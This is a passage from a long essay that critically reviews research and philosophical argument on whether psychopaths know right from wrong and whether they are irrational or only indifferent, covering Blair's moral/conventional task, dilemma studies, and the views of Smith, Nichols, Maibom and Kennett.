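Cooperman finds the possibility that Larsen is right more disturbing than psychopathy itself. If Larsen is right, people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and could stop themselves, but don't care to. We would then have to explain what they do by their reasons, and could blame them without reservation. But Larsen's argument supports this conclusion only if the lack of a common defect means that nobody in the group has any defect. Researchers who keep averaging Colin's and Dean's results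 could find no defect in the group even if each man had a defect of his own.

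## Since 1995: testing whether psychopaths know right from wrong

If Larsen is right, psychopaths know exactly what they are doing to people. Brain scans can't show whether they also know that it is wrong, so psychologists have tried asking them. In the 1970s and 1980s most used Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, whose six stages run from self-interest to universal principles. *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2012) lists the conflicting results: some studies placed psychopaths lower than other people, one placed them higher, and others found no difference. Kohlberg's method also gives credit for a well-argued answer, so it could overrate psychopaths, because superficial charm is one of the symptoms of psychopathy.

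### The moral/conventional task

Around 1980 the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others developed a different test, originally for children. The experimenter describes something a child did at school and asks the same few questions about each act. Most people, including very young children, distinguish between the acts roughly like this:

| Question | A girl pulls another girl's hair until she cries | A boy talks in class |
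|---|---|---|
| Was it all right to do that? | No | No |
| How bad was it? | Very bad | Slightly bad |
| Why was it bad? | It hurt her | It's against the rules |
| What if the teacher had said that anyone could do it? | It would still be wrong | Then it would be all right |

The question about the teacher matters most. *Psychopaths and blame* calls talking in class authority-dependent, because someone has the power to make it acceptable. Most people think no teacher could make it acceptable to pull a child's hair. Psychologists therefore call talking in class a conventional wrong and hair-pulling a moral one, and children as young as three can tell the two kinds apart.

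This looked like a fair test of Cleckley's idea that his patients used moral words without understanding them, because although everyone has heard that hitting is wrong, hardly anyone has been told whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it.

### Blair's experiment

James Blair published the first results for adult psychopaths in 1995. He thought that psychopaths lack the normal reaction to other people's distress, so he expected them to treat hair-pulling the way other people treat talking in class, as wrong only because it gets a child into trouble.

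Blair tested 20 male offenders, ten of whom were psychopathic. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his subjects as psychiatric patients legally classed as having psychopathic disorder, a category Parliament created in 1959. That category was very broad, so Blair also used the PCL-R. Sackris explains that Blair scored the ten psychopathic men from their files and left out four of the 20 items. Their adjusted scores averaged 31.6, but Blair did not report whether any fell below 30.

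For both kinds of story, Blair asked each group whether the act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether the teacher's permission would make it acceptable. The comparison group drew the usual distinction on all three questions, while the psychopathic group drew no reliable distinction on any. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when asked why an act was wrong. As Sackris points out, the study's very influential conclusion rests on the six of the ten psychopathic men who failed to draw the distinction normally.

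According to Koenigs and colleagues, the psychopathic men in Blair's experiment rated the moral wrongs normally but were abnormally severe about the conventional ones. They treated conventional wrongs like moral ones, tending to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. People who cite the experiment sometimes mistakenly take it to show that a psychopath thinks of assault as the rest of us think of wearing pyjamas to school.

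Blair's patients said that hitting was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. That is the right answer, although it means less because they said the same about talking. If the petrol-station robber thought of robbery much as drivers think of a parking restriction, he should give the opposite kind of answer, that hitting the attendant would be fine in a country where the law allowed it.

Blair thought these men were so severe because they wanted to convince the staff that treatment was working and, unable to tell which rules really mattered, condemned everything. Sackris suggests more simply that they may have wanted to look especially moral. But the men in the comparison group, who were also detained offenders and presumably just as keen to get out, gave the usual answers. A good liar would also have had little reason to be so strict, since it sounds odd to insist that no teacher may ever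 let children talk. So the result is some evidence that the six men did not know what the normal answer was, though they may have known it and overdone their act.

Results from younger offenders make Blair's explanation harder to accept. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), note that psychopathic adults judged most acts to be forbidden, while psychopathic juveniles judged most to be permissible. They find it unclear why the same emotional deficit would lead to opposite mistakes at different ages. Perhaps the juveniles had less practice at giving the answers doctors wanted. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, discusses a different finding, that juveniles with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormal moral reasoning than adults do. It suggests that the adults may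 have matured or become better at presenting themselves.

### Taking away the reason to look good

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a version of the task in which condemning everything would not improve a prisoner's score. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, while the other half were wrong only because of a rule. The prisoners had to sort the acts into these two groups, so a man who said every act would be wrong even without a rule would misclassify half of them.

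The prisoners' total scores on the checklist did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some of the checklist's individual facets did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. With 109 people, they had about a nine in ten chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, which psychologists consider moderate, but would probably have missed a correlation of 0.15. So they can rule out a large deficit more confidently than a small one.

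However, the new format also made the task easier. Blair's patients had to notice for themselves that a teacher's permission makes talking acceptable but not hair-pulling. The prisoners knew in advance that there were two kinds of wrong, and how many of each to look for. A man could do well just by remembering that people get much angrier about assault than about table manners, even if he saw no other difference between them.

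Sackris writes that attempts to replicate Blair's result have failed "without exception", which is a little too strong. Two of the five works he cites did not use the moral/conventional task. Cima and colleagues used dilemmas, and an experiment by Blair's team measured sweating. A third study, of 115 adolescent offenders, partly replicated the result. The most psychopathic offenders drew the distinction as well as the others under the normal rules, but when the rules changed to permit the acts, they drew it less clearly than a group with middling scores. Still, Blair's result looks much weaker now than it did in 1995, since it came from so few men and largely disappeared once participants had nothing to gain by judging strictly.

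Ordinary people do not always draw the distinction either. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about harms such as whipping a sailor. Many condemned whipping on a modern ship but accepted it on a ship 300 years ago, when it was allowed. They presumably understood that whipping hurts. So someone can think that whether a serious harm is wrong depends on the rules and still have a normal grasp of morality.

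### Runaway trains

Researchers have also used dilemmas, which are useful because they have no standard answer to memorise. In the best-known pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the person. Researchers call harms like the push "personal" and harms like the switch "impersonal", and one theory is that people reject personal harms because they find the thought of them upsetting. Patients with frontal-lobe damage like that of Damasio's accountant accept personal harms more often than other people do. If psychopaths' feelings are similarly flat, they should also accept these harms more often.

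Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men from outside. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, with no significant differences between the groups. A stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other groups but not in the psychopathic men, suggesting that their emotions were flat. The researchers concluded that this kind of judgement does not require normal emotions, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

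The paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. The experiment did not measure whether the men cared about right and wrong, because a stress hormone shows how alarmed a man is for himself. The evidence that they knew right from wrong is also weaker than it sounds. The study had only 14 psychopaths, and it counted anyone who scored 26 or more as one. In four of the 11 dilemmas where a personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other participants. These differences may have been due to chance, but the study had too few men to rule out a real difference.

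Koenigs and colleagues did find a difference. They compared 24 prisoners in Wisconsin who scored at least 30 with 24 who scored 20 or less. The psychopathic prisoners accepted 76 percent of the impersonal acts and the others 59 percent. For personal harms the figures were 54 and 46 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then divided the psychopaths into a calm half and an anxious half of 12 men each. The calm men accepted 58 percent of the personal harms, significantly more than the non-psychopathic prisoners did. The anxious men accepted 49 percent. The researchers concluded that moral judgement about personal harm is abnormal only in calm psychopaths.

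This conclusion depends on the calm and anxious men differing from each other, but they did not differ significantly on the main test. Another test came closer to significance, but its figures are what one gets by treating each man's ten answers as if they came from ten different men, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The result for impersonal acts is firmer, but some of those acts, such as lying on a tax return to save money, do not involve sacrificing one person to save five.

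Both studies also asked "Would you…?", and what people would do can differ from what they think is right. I might think it wrong to cheat on my taxes but admit that I would do it anyway. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* covers both questions, and its title states the result. If that is right, the Wisconsin prisoners may have differed from the others in what they were willing to do rather than in what they thought was wrong.

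Someone may be willing to push the man off the bridge because he cares a great deal about the five, because he does not mind killing the one, or because he would rather do something than nothing. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, used dilemmas designed to separate these motives. They vary whether the harm would bring a greater benefit, since someone who would push the man for a trivial benefit is not doing it for the greater good. They also vary whether the moral rule forbids acting or requires it.

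*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research with this method, describes an experiment on whether psychopathic people are ignorant of society's standards or indifferent to them. The researchers asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people only misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy should be related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that a different understanding of society's standards and different personal standards both played a part. However, the participants were American online workers, and probably few would score 30 or more on Hare's checklist.

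The dilemma studies may disagree partly because psychopaths vary. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that the checklist's four facets were related to people's answers in opposite directions. A study with more men like Colin could therefore get quite different results from one with more men like Dean.

Dilemmas about killing may also be too easy a test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked separately about causing fear, psychopathy did affect the answers. Hare's bank robber could not see why a teller had vomited over the money, but he would presumably have known that it was wrong to shoot her.

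In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgement. People with higher psychopathy scores answered dilemmas somewhat differently and reasoned about morality at a slightly lower level, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in answers to dilemmas and about 1 percent in moral reasoning. By comparison, colour-blindness would account for most of the mistakes people make in sorting coloured wools. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many studies in this field use students and other volunteers, few of whom are psychopaths, and a severe deficit in a small group could disappear in the average. But the studies of prisoners don't clearly show such a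 deficit either, though one would expect them to if psychopaths were blind to morality.

### Reactions too fast to fake

Rehearsed answers are less of a problem in Sinnott-Armstrong's priming task. He reports that prisoners high in psychopathy reacted weakly or not at all to words such as "murder". He took the idea for the task from research on implicit bias, which has found that many people who believe in racial equality still have automatic negative reactions to some races. He and his collaborators used a technique called process dissociation to separate automatic reactions from deliberate answers.

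It works roughly like this. Suppose a man sees the word "murder" for an instant, followed by a second word, and has to say whether the second word names something wrong. He says yes 90 percent of the time when it does, and 30 percent of the time when it names something harmless, such as baking. If he had complete control of his answers, these figures would be 100 and 0. If he ignored the second word and just followed his reaction to "murder", they would be equal. The gap of 60 points is an estimate of how often he was in control. On the other 40 percent of trials he answered automatically, and since he condemned harmless things on 30 percent of trials, his automatic reaction was negative three quarters of the time. If "murder" meant nothing to him, he would be guessing, and it would be negative about half the time.

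Nicola Gray, Robert Snowden and colleagues had found something similar in 2003 with a different task. Psychopathic murderers had a weaker automatic association between violent words and unpleasant ones than other murderers did. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one method, although Sinnott-Armstrong's summary of his experiments gives no sample sizes.

These experiments can reveal a difference in reaction that the other tests mostly missed. Two prisoners may both say that murder is wrong, but only one recoils from the word. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the prisoner who does not recoil is not making a moral judgement in the ordinary sense. He limits this conclusion to core wrongs such as murder and serious assault, because ordinary people do not share a reaction to controversial acts.

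His comparison with implicit bias seems to count against this conclusion. When a woman who believes in racial equality has a biased automatic reaction, we usually say that her reaction does not match her beliefs, not that she fails to understand equality or doesn't mean what she says. By the same reasoning, a prisoner could sincerely believe that murder is wrong even though he has no emotional reaction to the word. A pathologist who has examined hundreds of murder victims might also stop reacting to the word while still knowing what is wrong with murder.

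Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that the woman is ashamed of her bias and tries to correct it, and that the pathologist would be horrified if someone murdered her own brother. A psychopath shows no such reactions. This is a good reply, but it relies on what we know about the rest of the psychopath's life, not on the priming task.

### Sackris's argument

In 2020 Larsen and two psychologists, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, reviewed 25 years of research on people diagnosed as psychopaths using the checklist. Sackris quotes their conclusion that such people appear "equally capable compared with controls" in making moral judgements. This is roughly consistent with the 2018 meta-analysis, though "equally" is a strong word given the small difference found there. But Sackris also describes a brain-imaging study by Samantha Fede and colleagues in which diagnosed psychopaths more often rated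 wrong acts as "not wrong".

Sackris, who has worked with Larsen, thinks the search for a moral deficit was bound to fail. He argues that if psychopaths had impaired moral judgement but could otherwise reason normally, there would have to be a part of the brain, or a set of emotions, devoted to moral judgement. The evidence suggests that there isn't one, so he concludes that nobody can lose moral judgement and still reason normally about everything else.

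Sackris has good support for the claim that no part of the brain is devoted to morality. Different moral tasks seem to use different brain regions, and those regions also do other jobs. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom he cites, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. We use the same quick reactions and slow reasoning whether we are choosing lunch or deciding whether to lie. Maudsley's suggestion that moral feeling has its own centre in the brain now looks very unlikely.

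However, somebody can do badly at one kind of judgement without having lost a faculty devoted to it. A judge who cannot read French, and so reads every document in a case except the French ones, will decide most cases well and cases from Quebec badly. Her general ability to judge is sound, but she lacks some of the information she needs. On Blair's account, a psychopath's reasoning is likewise intact, but other people's distress hardly affects it. Sackris's argument rules out a broken moral faculty, but it does not rule out this kind of explanation.

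Sackris anticipates part of this reply. He argues that a person with dulled emotions would have trouble with every decision, since even our choices of food and clothes depend partly on how we feel about them. He mentions a patient of Damasio's who hardly spoke after a brain injury and later explained that nothing had "mattered". He adds that if psychopaths' emotions were dulled, we would not expect so many of them to be impulsive and promiscuous.

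This is evidence against the theory that psychopaths feel very little of anything, but not against the theory that they feel little for other people. Colin enjoys money, comfort and attention, and chooses his suits without difficulty. The men in Blair's skin-conductance study reacted normally to a picture of a shark but weakly to crying faces. A man who wants things as much as anyone else but is not held back by other people's pain might well be impulsive and promiscuous.

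Sackris could answer that responding to distress is not a specifically moral emotion either, since we also do it when comforting friends or watching films. He is probably right, but then someone who lacks this response should be odd in those areas too, and psychopaths are. Cleckley's patients could not love anybody, and tragedy did not move them. The supposed paradox of a man who is normal in everything except morality comes from taking descriptions of the psychopath's charm too literally.

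Patients with brain damage also show that moral judgement can change selectively. Cima and colleagues point out that people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes answer most moral dilemmas normally, and differ mainly when a very unpleasant act would do a great deal of good. These patients have not lost a moral faculty, and they have other problems too, as Damasio's accountant did when he tried to choose a restaurant. So Sackris is probably right that nobody loses only his morality, but a person can lose enough of it to matter.

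### Ignorance, indifference and judgement

The evidence is mostly against the idea that psychopaths do not know which acts are morally wrong. Most of them can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they answer moral dilemmas much as other people do. If the petrol-station robber was typical, he knew that clubbing the attendant was worse than parking on a yellow line, and that it would still have been wrong if the law had allowed it.

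He may still have failed to grasp how bad it was for the attendant. The best evidence for this more limited ignorance is that Blair's patients seldom mentioned the victim, and that people with psychopathic traits make unusual judgements about frightening others. But both findings would also make sense if these people understood the harm perfectly well and thought it unimportant.

Questionnaires about what people value support the view that psychopaths know right from wrong but are indifferent to it. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five kinds of moral concern, such as preventing harm, fairness and respect for authority. Men with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Gay, Vitacco and colleagues, in *Relations among psychopathy, moral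 competence, and moral intuitions* (2018), found the same two differences among 121 students and 205 other volunteers. Yet the more psychopathic people in these samples could tell moral from immoral decisions as well as anyone else. Lying is less of a problem here than usual, because a psychopath trying to make a good impression would claim to care about harm.

These answers fit equally well with a man who has judged that other people's safety matters less than his own ends. Someone who marks preventing harm as unimportant has at least stated a ranking, but ticking a form takes a few seconds, whereas Townley defended his ranking for months while facing hanging. None of these studies asked the same people again later, or checked whether they kept to their ranking when they themselves could be hurt.

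We also learn little about self-control from the experiments. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects were under no pressure to answer quickly, and suggest that psychopaths' emotional problems may appear mainly under such pressure. Dean might explain sensibly, when calm, why it is wrong to break a man's jaw, and still break one later the same day.

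## 1994 to today: is the psychopath irrational or only indifferent?

Suppose the petrol-station robber knew that clubbing the attendant was wrong, as most of the evidence suggests, and did it because he did not care. Philosophers disagree about whether such a man is irrational. He might be making a mistake, like someone who knows that the last bus leaves at ten and sets off for it at eleven. Or he might reason well and simply not want what most people want.

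Philosophers first discussed this question using imaginary people. In 1751 David Hume described a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and so pays his debts and keeps his word, but cheats whenever he can profit without getting caught. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument that would convince the knave. He thought most people refrain from cheating because the idea repels them.

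Later philosophers discussed the amoralist, who accepts that an act is wrong but is not moved by this to avoid it. In 1972 Philippa Foot asked why such a man could not treat the moral "should" as most of us treat the "should" of etiquette. Someone who eats peas off his knife may know that he shouldn't and still see no reason to stop.

### Whether a moral judgement has to motivate

Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, deny that there could be an amoralist. They think that anyone who judges an act wrong is moved, at least if he is rational, not to do it. Montello (2011), in *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation*, gives the example of a woman at a supermarket checkout who thinks she should go to the gym instead of eating a chocolate bar. She may have no inclination to go. But if she hears gunfire outside and judges that she ought to help the wounded, she will feel some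 pull to do it, even if she is too frightened to move. Internalists think this pull is part of what it means to make a moral judgement. They think someone who says he ought to help but feels no pull has misunderstood "ought", just as someone who asks a barren woman when her baby is due has misunderstood "barren".

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a version of this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The second possibility covers people whose motivation has broken down, such as a man in despair who knows that he ought to phone his sister but feels no inclination to. Something has gone wrong with him by his own standards.

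Psychopaths look like real amoralists, so philosophers have used them in an argument against internalism:

1. If Smith's internalism is true, anyone who judges an act wrong is moved at least a little not to do it, unless he is practically irrational.
2. Some psychopaths judge that robbery is wrong.
3. These psychopaths are not moved even a little to avoid it.
4. They are not practically irrational.
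5. So Smith's internalism is false.

The conclusion follows, so an internalist has to reject the second, third or fourth premise. Most of the debate concerns the second and fourth, but the third is also doubtful. The robbery shows only that the man wanted beer more than he wanted to spare the attendant. To find out whether he was moved at all, we would have to know what he would do if he could get the beer just as easily without hurting anyone. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, quotes a psychopath who, when asked whether he felt bad about hurting people, answered "Yeah, sometimes" before comparing it to squashing a bug. If he sometimes felt even a faint reluctance, he was not a counterexample to internalism on those occasions.

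### Smith's reply to the amoralist

Smith rejected the second premise. He thought that amoralists use moral words only in inverted commas. An atheist can call a shrine holy and mean only that believers treat it as holy, and an amoralist who calls robbery wrong likewise means only that other people call it wrong. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who names colours reliably with the help of a machine but arguably doesn't fully grasp what "red" means. Cleckley had compared his patients to the colour-blind in much the same way.

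Tovar-Bohórquez (2026) points out in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths* that Smith was writing about amoralists in general and did not explicitly discuss psychopathy. But other internalists have applied his answer to psychopaths, and they have some evidence for it. Wonderly describes a man who told an interviewer how he had kidnapped, raped and killed a woman, and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship. It is hard to believe he meant by "caring" what the rest of us mean.

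The usual objection is that nobody could test Smith's reply. A psychopath might sort right from wrong without error, explain each wrong by what it does to the victim and judge new cases correctly. An internalist could still say that his judgements aren't sincere because they don't motivate him. If sincerity requires motivation, no experiment could find an amoralist, someone who judges sincerely but isn't motivated.

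To avoid this, the two sides would need a test for moral judgement that doesn't depend on motivation. Some philosophers proposed the moral/conventional task, but the evidence that psychopaths fail it now looks weak. The philosopher Adina Roskies also doubts that someone has to pass it to make moral judgements. She thinks that even if psychopaths' moral concepts are impaired, they are probably still moral concepts, just as a child who thinks whales are fish still has a concept of a whale, though a faulty one.

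Smith could answer that internalism is a claim about what words mean, so it doesn't need a survey to support it, just as we don't need one to know that barren women do not have babies. This is fair, but it means psychopaths can't support internalism either. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has called them "a useful piece of supporting evidence" for it, because they seem to lack both moral motivation and moral competence. But that would be evidence only if it were possible to find one without the other.

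Smith had a separate argument for internalism that doesn't mention amoralists. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation soon changes too. His opponents, called externalists, have to explain this by a general desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thought this made good people sound like fetishists about morality, since a good friend visits you in hospital because you are ill, not because visiting is right. Externalists can reply that people often have both motives, and that the desire to do right is useful when concern for the friend fades.

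Roskies offers a counterexample that avoids the dispute about mouthing words, because patients like Damasio's accountant learned what "wrong" means in the ordinary way, long before their brain damage. In her view, they still make moral judgements but are no longer inclined to act on them. This is a serious problem for the strict version of internalism, on which moral judgements always motivate. It is less of a problem for Smith's version, because a man who takes hours to choose a restaurant probably counts as practically irrational. According to Montello, Roskies considers Smith's version too weak to be worth debating.

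### Reason or feeling

Even if every sincere moral judgement motivates, we can still ask what kind of failure the robber's was. Moral rationalists think that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a man who gives no weight to the attendant's safety is reasoning badly, whatever he cares about. Moral sentimentalists such as Hume think that moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy. On their view, a man without these feelings lacks something important, but, like someone who never finds anything funny, he need not have made an error.

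Both sides can say that psychopaths are insensitive to moral reasons, but Finlay (2011) warns in *The Selves and the Shoemaker* that this could mean either that they are ignorant of those reasons or that they are indifferent to them.

Smith is a rationalist as well as an internalist. He thinks we have reason to do what we would want if we were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and checking whether our desires fit together and make sense. He expects that people who did all this would end up wanting the same things, though he concedes he can't prove it. A psychopath who met these conditions and still cared nothing for the attendant would show he was wrong.

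The philosopher Chris Zarpentine thinks there may well be such psychopaths, because what they lack is feeling. Smith had accused similar imaginary characters of intellectual arrogance, because nearly everybody disagrees with them about how to treat other people and they can't say why their opinion should count for more. Zarpentine replies that agreement is impressive only if people reached it by reasoning. He quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought the moral progress of the past two centuries owed more to "sad and sentimental stories" than to any better understanding of reason. If Rorty is right, a psychopath could say that the rest of us agree because the same stories moved us.

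### Nichols's argument from psychopaths

In 2002 the American philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's finding that psychopaths do badly on the moral/conventional task to argue against rationalism. He took the finding to show that their moral judgement is impaired, and argued that poor reasoning can't be the cause, because small children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities pass the task. Psychopaths do lack a normal emotional response to suffering, and Nichols concluded that this response is part of ordinary moral judgement. In his account, we have rules against harming people, and we treat these rules as special because the acts they forbid upset us independently of the rules.

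Nichols's argument depends on psychopaths being bad at moral judgement, while the argument against internalism depends on their being good enough at it to judge sincerely that robbery is wrong. A philosopher could use both by saying that psychopaths make moral judgements of an inferior kind, but an internalist will reply that these don't count as moral judgements. The evidence since 2002 has mostly supported the argument against internalism and weakened Nichols's. If psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention about as well as other people, he has no impairment to explain.

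Even if they can't, the emotion might be needed only for learning. A child who is born deaf may have trouble learning to speak, but hearing is not part of what sentences mean. Prinz, who thinks that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, calls psychopathy "the perfect test case". He argues that psychopaths' weak fear and sadness prevent them from developing guilt or distress at other people's distress. Heidi Maibom, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, responds that if a lack of fear impairs a child's ability to learn from reward and punishment, it impairs a rational ability, so a rationalist can accept this whole explanation. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), Kennett also concludes that the evidence cited against rationalism is perfectly compatible with it.

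### Maibom: psychopaths reason badly

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) goes further and denies that psychopaths reason well. They focus narrowly on what they want, overrate their abilities and are slow to change course when a plan fails. She thinks this makes them worse at choosing means to their ends and at fitting their intentions to the foreseeable results. It also makes them worse at applying Kant's test for moral decisions, which asks whether you could will that everyone act on the same principle as you. To apply it, the robber would have to turn his attention from the beer he wanted and imagine a world in which anyone short of cash clubs the nearest shopkeeper. She concludes that rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as sentimentalists can.

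Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti object that psychopaths' mistakes in laboratory tasks may come from missing information rather than bad reasoning. A man who doesn't notice a sign that the bridge is closed will take the wrong route without having reasoned badly from what he knew. The card game supports this objection to some extent, since psychopathic prisoners stopped at a sensible point when they had to pause and could see their results. Maibom could reply that reasoning well includes looking for relevant information.

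It is also unclear how bad planning could lead to cruelty. Plenty of disorganised people are kind, and Hare's sailboat swindler planned well but was still dishonest. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. Calling the swindler irrational is false if the word means bad at getting what one wants. If it means indifferent to moral reasons, the claim is true, but only because the rationalist has defined the word that way.

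### Kennett: empathy and autism

Kennett's *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) compared psychopaths with autistic people. Her argument, as Bollard sets it out, starts from clinical descriptions in which both groups lack empathy. Many autistic people are nevertheless conscientious and care a great deal about doing right, unlike psychopaths. If both groups lack empathy but only psychopaths are amoral, a lack of empathy can't be what makes them amoral. Kennett concluded that the important difference is what she calls reverence for reason, a concern to find out what one has reason to do and then to do it. She was writing only about autistic people who were then called high-functioning.

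One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who once met a person sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what, and eventually realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be. Smith thought this motive made good people sound like fetishists. In Sinclair's position it seems admirable, because someone who can't sense what another person needs has to care about getting it right in order to find out.

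Bollard objects that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is responding to it with a fitting emotion. In one study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. In another study, autistic adults had trouble telling from photographs what people were feeling, but had normal emotional reactions once the researchers told them.

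Two boys in Bollard's paper show the difference. Jerry, an autistic 14-year-old, left his family during a day trip and walked ten miles back to their hotel. It had not occurred to him that they would worry. Pete, a 17-year-old patient of Cleckley's, refused when his sick mother, who was plainly in pain, asked him to fetch some things from the shops. Jerry would presumably have told his family where he was going if he had known how they would feel, but Pete could see how his mother felt and it made no difference to him.

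If autistic people mostly respond to suffering they notice, they and psychopaths don't share a lack of empathy, and Kennett's comparison cannot rule empathy out. Sinclair may have wanted to comfort the person out of sympathy, or just to do what people normally do. Bollard accepts that reverence for reason matters but thinks affective empathy helps people see when they have a duty. Kant himself wrote that we should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the painful feelings we have there prompt us to do what the thought of duty alone might not.

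Other critics doubt that autistic people are generally bad at understanding others. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, pointed out that non-autistic people also often misread autistic people, so much of the difficulty may come from a mismatch between the two groups. Bollard's contrast may also oversimplify psychopaths, who showed nearly normal brain activity in Meffert's experiment when they tried to feel what someone else felt. A more modest version of Kennett's point survives these criticisms. People who find it hard to put themselves in someone else's place can still be thoroughly moral, so morality doesn't depend on being good at that.

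### How the robber should treat himself

These views differ on how the robber should behave when his decisions affect only him. If Nichols is right, the robber should look after himself as well as anyone does, because lacking a response to other people's suffering shouldn't make him careless of his own. This fits the sailboat swindler, but it fits the robber less well, since he risked years in prison to save himself a walk. Prinz can explain that risk more easily, because he thinks psychopaths also lack normal fear. If he is right, the robber should also take foolish risks when nobody else is involved, such as swimming out too far.

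Maibom's account suggests that the robber neglects his own interests and other people's for the same reason, and at the same moments: he is fixed on something he wants. On her account, if a friend in the car said, "You'll get five years for that," he might well put the wood down. The friend might instead say, "You could crack that man's skull." If the first remark would stop him but the second wouldn't, narrow attention explains why the robbery was stupid but not why it was callous. Meffert's result gives some reason to think the second remark would have an effect, though a man who feels more in a scanner may still not walk home for his wallet instead of robbing someone.

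Kennett would expect the first remark to have less effect. She thinks that a psychopath is at best rational in the short term and has no coherent idea of his life as a whole. He may decide to become a professional athlete and by evening prefer to be a doctor, without doing anything to become either. The prospect of prison next year gives such a man hardly more reason to hold back than the injury to the attendant's skull does. If she is right, a police car by the pumps would stop him, but we should expect him to neglect his teeth and his savings even when he is calm and has just been reminded of them.

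On Smith's view, the robber either said "wrong" without really judging the robbery wrong, or he did judge it wrong and was irrationally unmoved. The first explanation implies nothing about how he treats himself. If the second is right, we might expect other judgements to leave him unmoved too, so that he would conclude that he ought to see a dentist but feel no inclination to go. If he always did what he thought best for himself, the second explanation would look doubtful. Smith could still say that the irrationality affects only moral judgements, but he would need evidence for this besides the robbery.

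### How much rests on disputed findings

Each side has built on findings that later work has weakened or complicated. Nichols relied on Blair's study of ten psychopathic men, Maibom on laboratory studies of attention that came largely from one research group, and Kennett on clinical descriptions of autism that many people now reject. By 2018 Maibom thought that most grand claims that psychopathy settles old philosophical debates were overblown. She argued that the documented deficits are often subtle, so philosophers should speak of weakened abilities rather than missing ones. She also worried that the studies mix calm psychopaths with anxious, impulsive ones. If they do, philosophers may be explaining a combination of callousness and bad planning that is less common than it seems.

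Recent work has not made the evidence easier to interpret. Tovar-Bohórquez counts the study by Cima and colleagues among those that attribute sound moral judgement but poor motivation to psychopaths. A few pages later he cites it to support the view that genuine moral judgement needs emotion. He also writes that it showed psychopaths can distinguish moral from conventional norms but don't reliably act on the distinction, although the study used dilemmas and did not measure the men's behaviour.

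He proposes that psychopaths make two kinds of moral judgement. For strategic reasons they say what society expects, while their typical behaviour shows their true judgements. By that standard, the robber must approve of robbery because he robs people. But a man who drinks every night and hates himself for it must also approve of drinking. We would lose the distinction between someone who acts against his judgement and someone who has none, which was the subject of the argument about internalism.

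Some rationalists have stopped trying to show that psychopaths reason badly. In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) draws on Damasio's work to propose instead that responding to reasons involves feelings. The attendant's safety would then be a reason for the robber even though he needs feelings to respond to it. This defence seems right, but it makes rationalism much harder to test, since a sentimentalist would expect the same brain scans and behaviour. Rationalists and sentimentalists would still disagree about whether the attendant's safety gives a reason to a man who will never care about it, and more data about psychopaths won't settle that.

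Maibom later suggested comparing psychopaths with ordinary people who have a blind spot. Many slave owners loved their own children but gave little thought to the suffering of the people they owned, which it was in their interest to ignore. They did not generally lack empathy or the ability to reason. If the robber's indifference is an extreme form of this, it would be odd to call him irrational but not the slave owners. A rationalist can consistently call both irrational, but then a defect specific to psychopaths would do little to support the rationalist's case.

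## 1962 to today: blame, excuse and punishment

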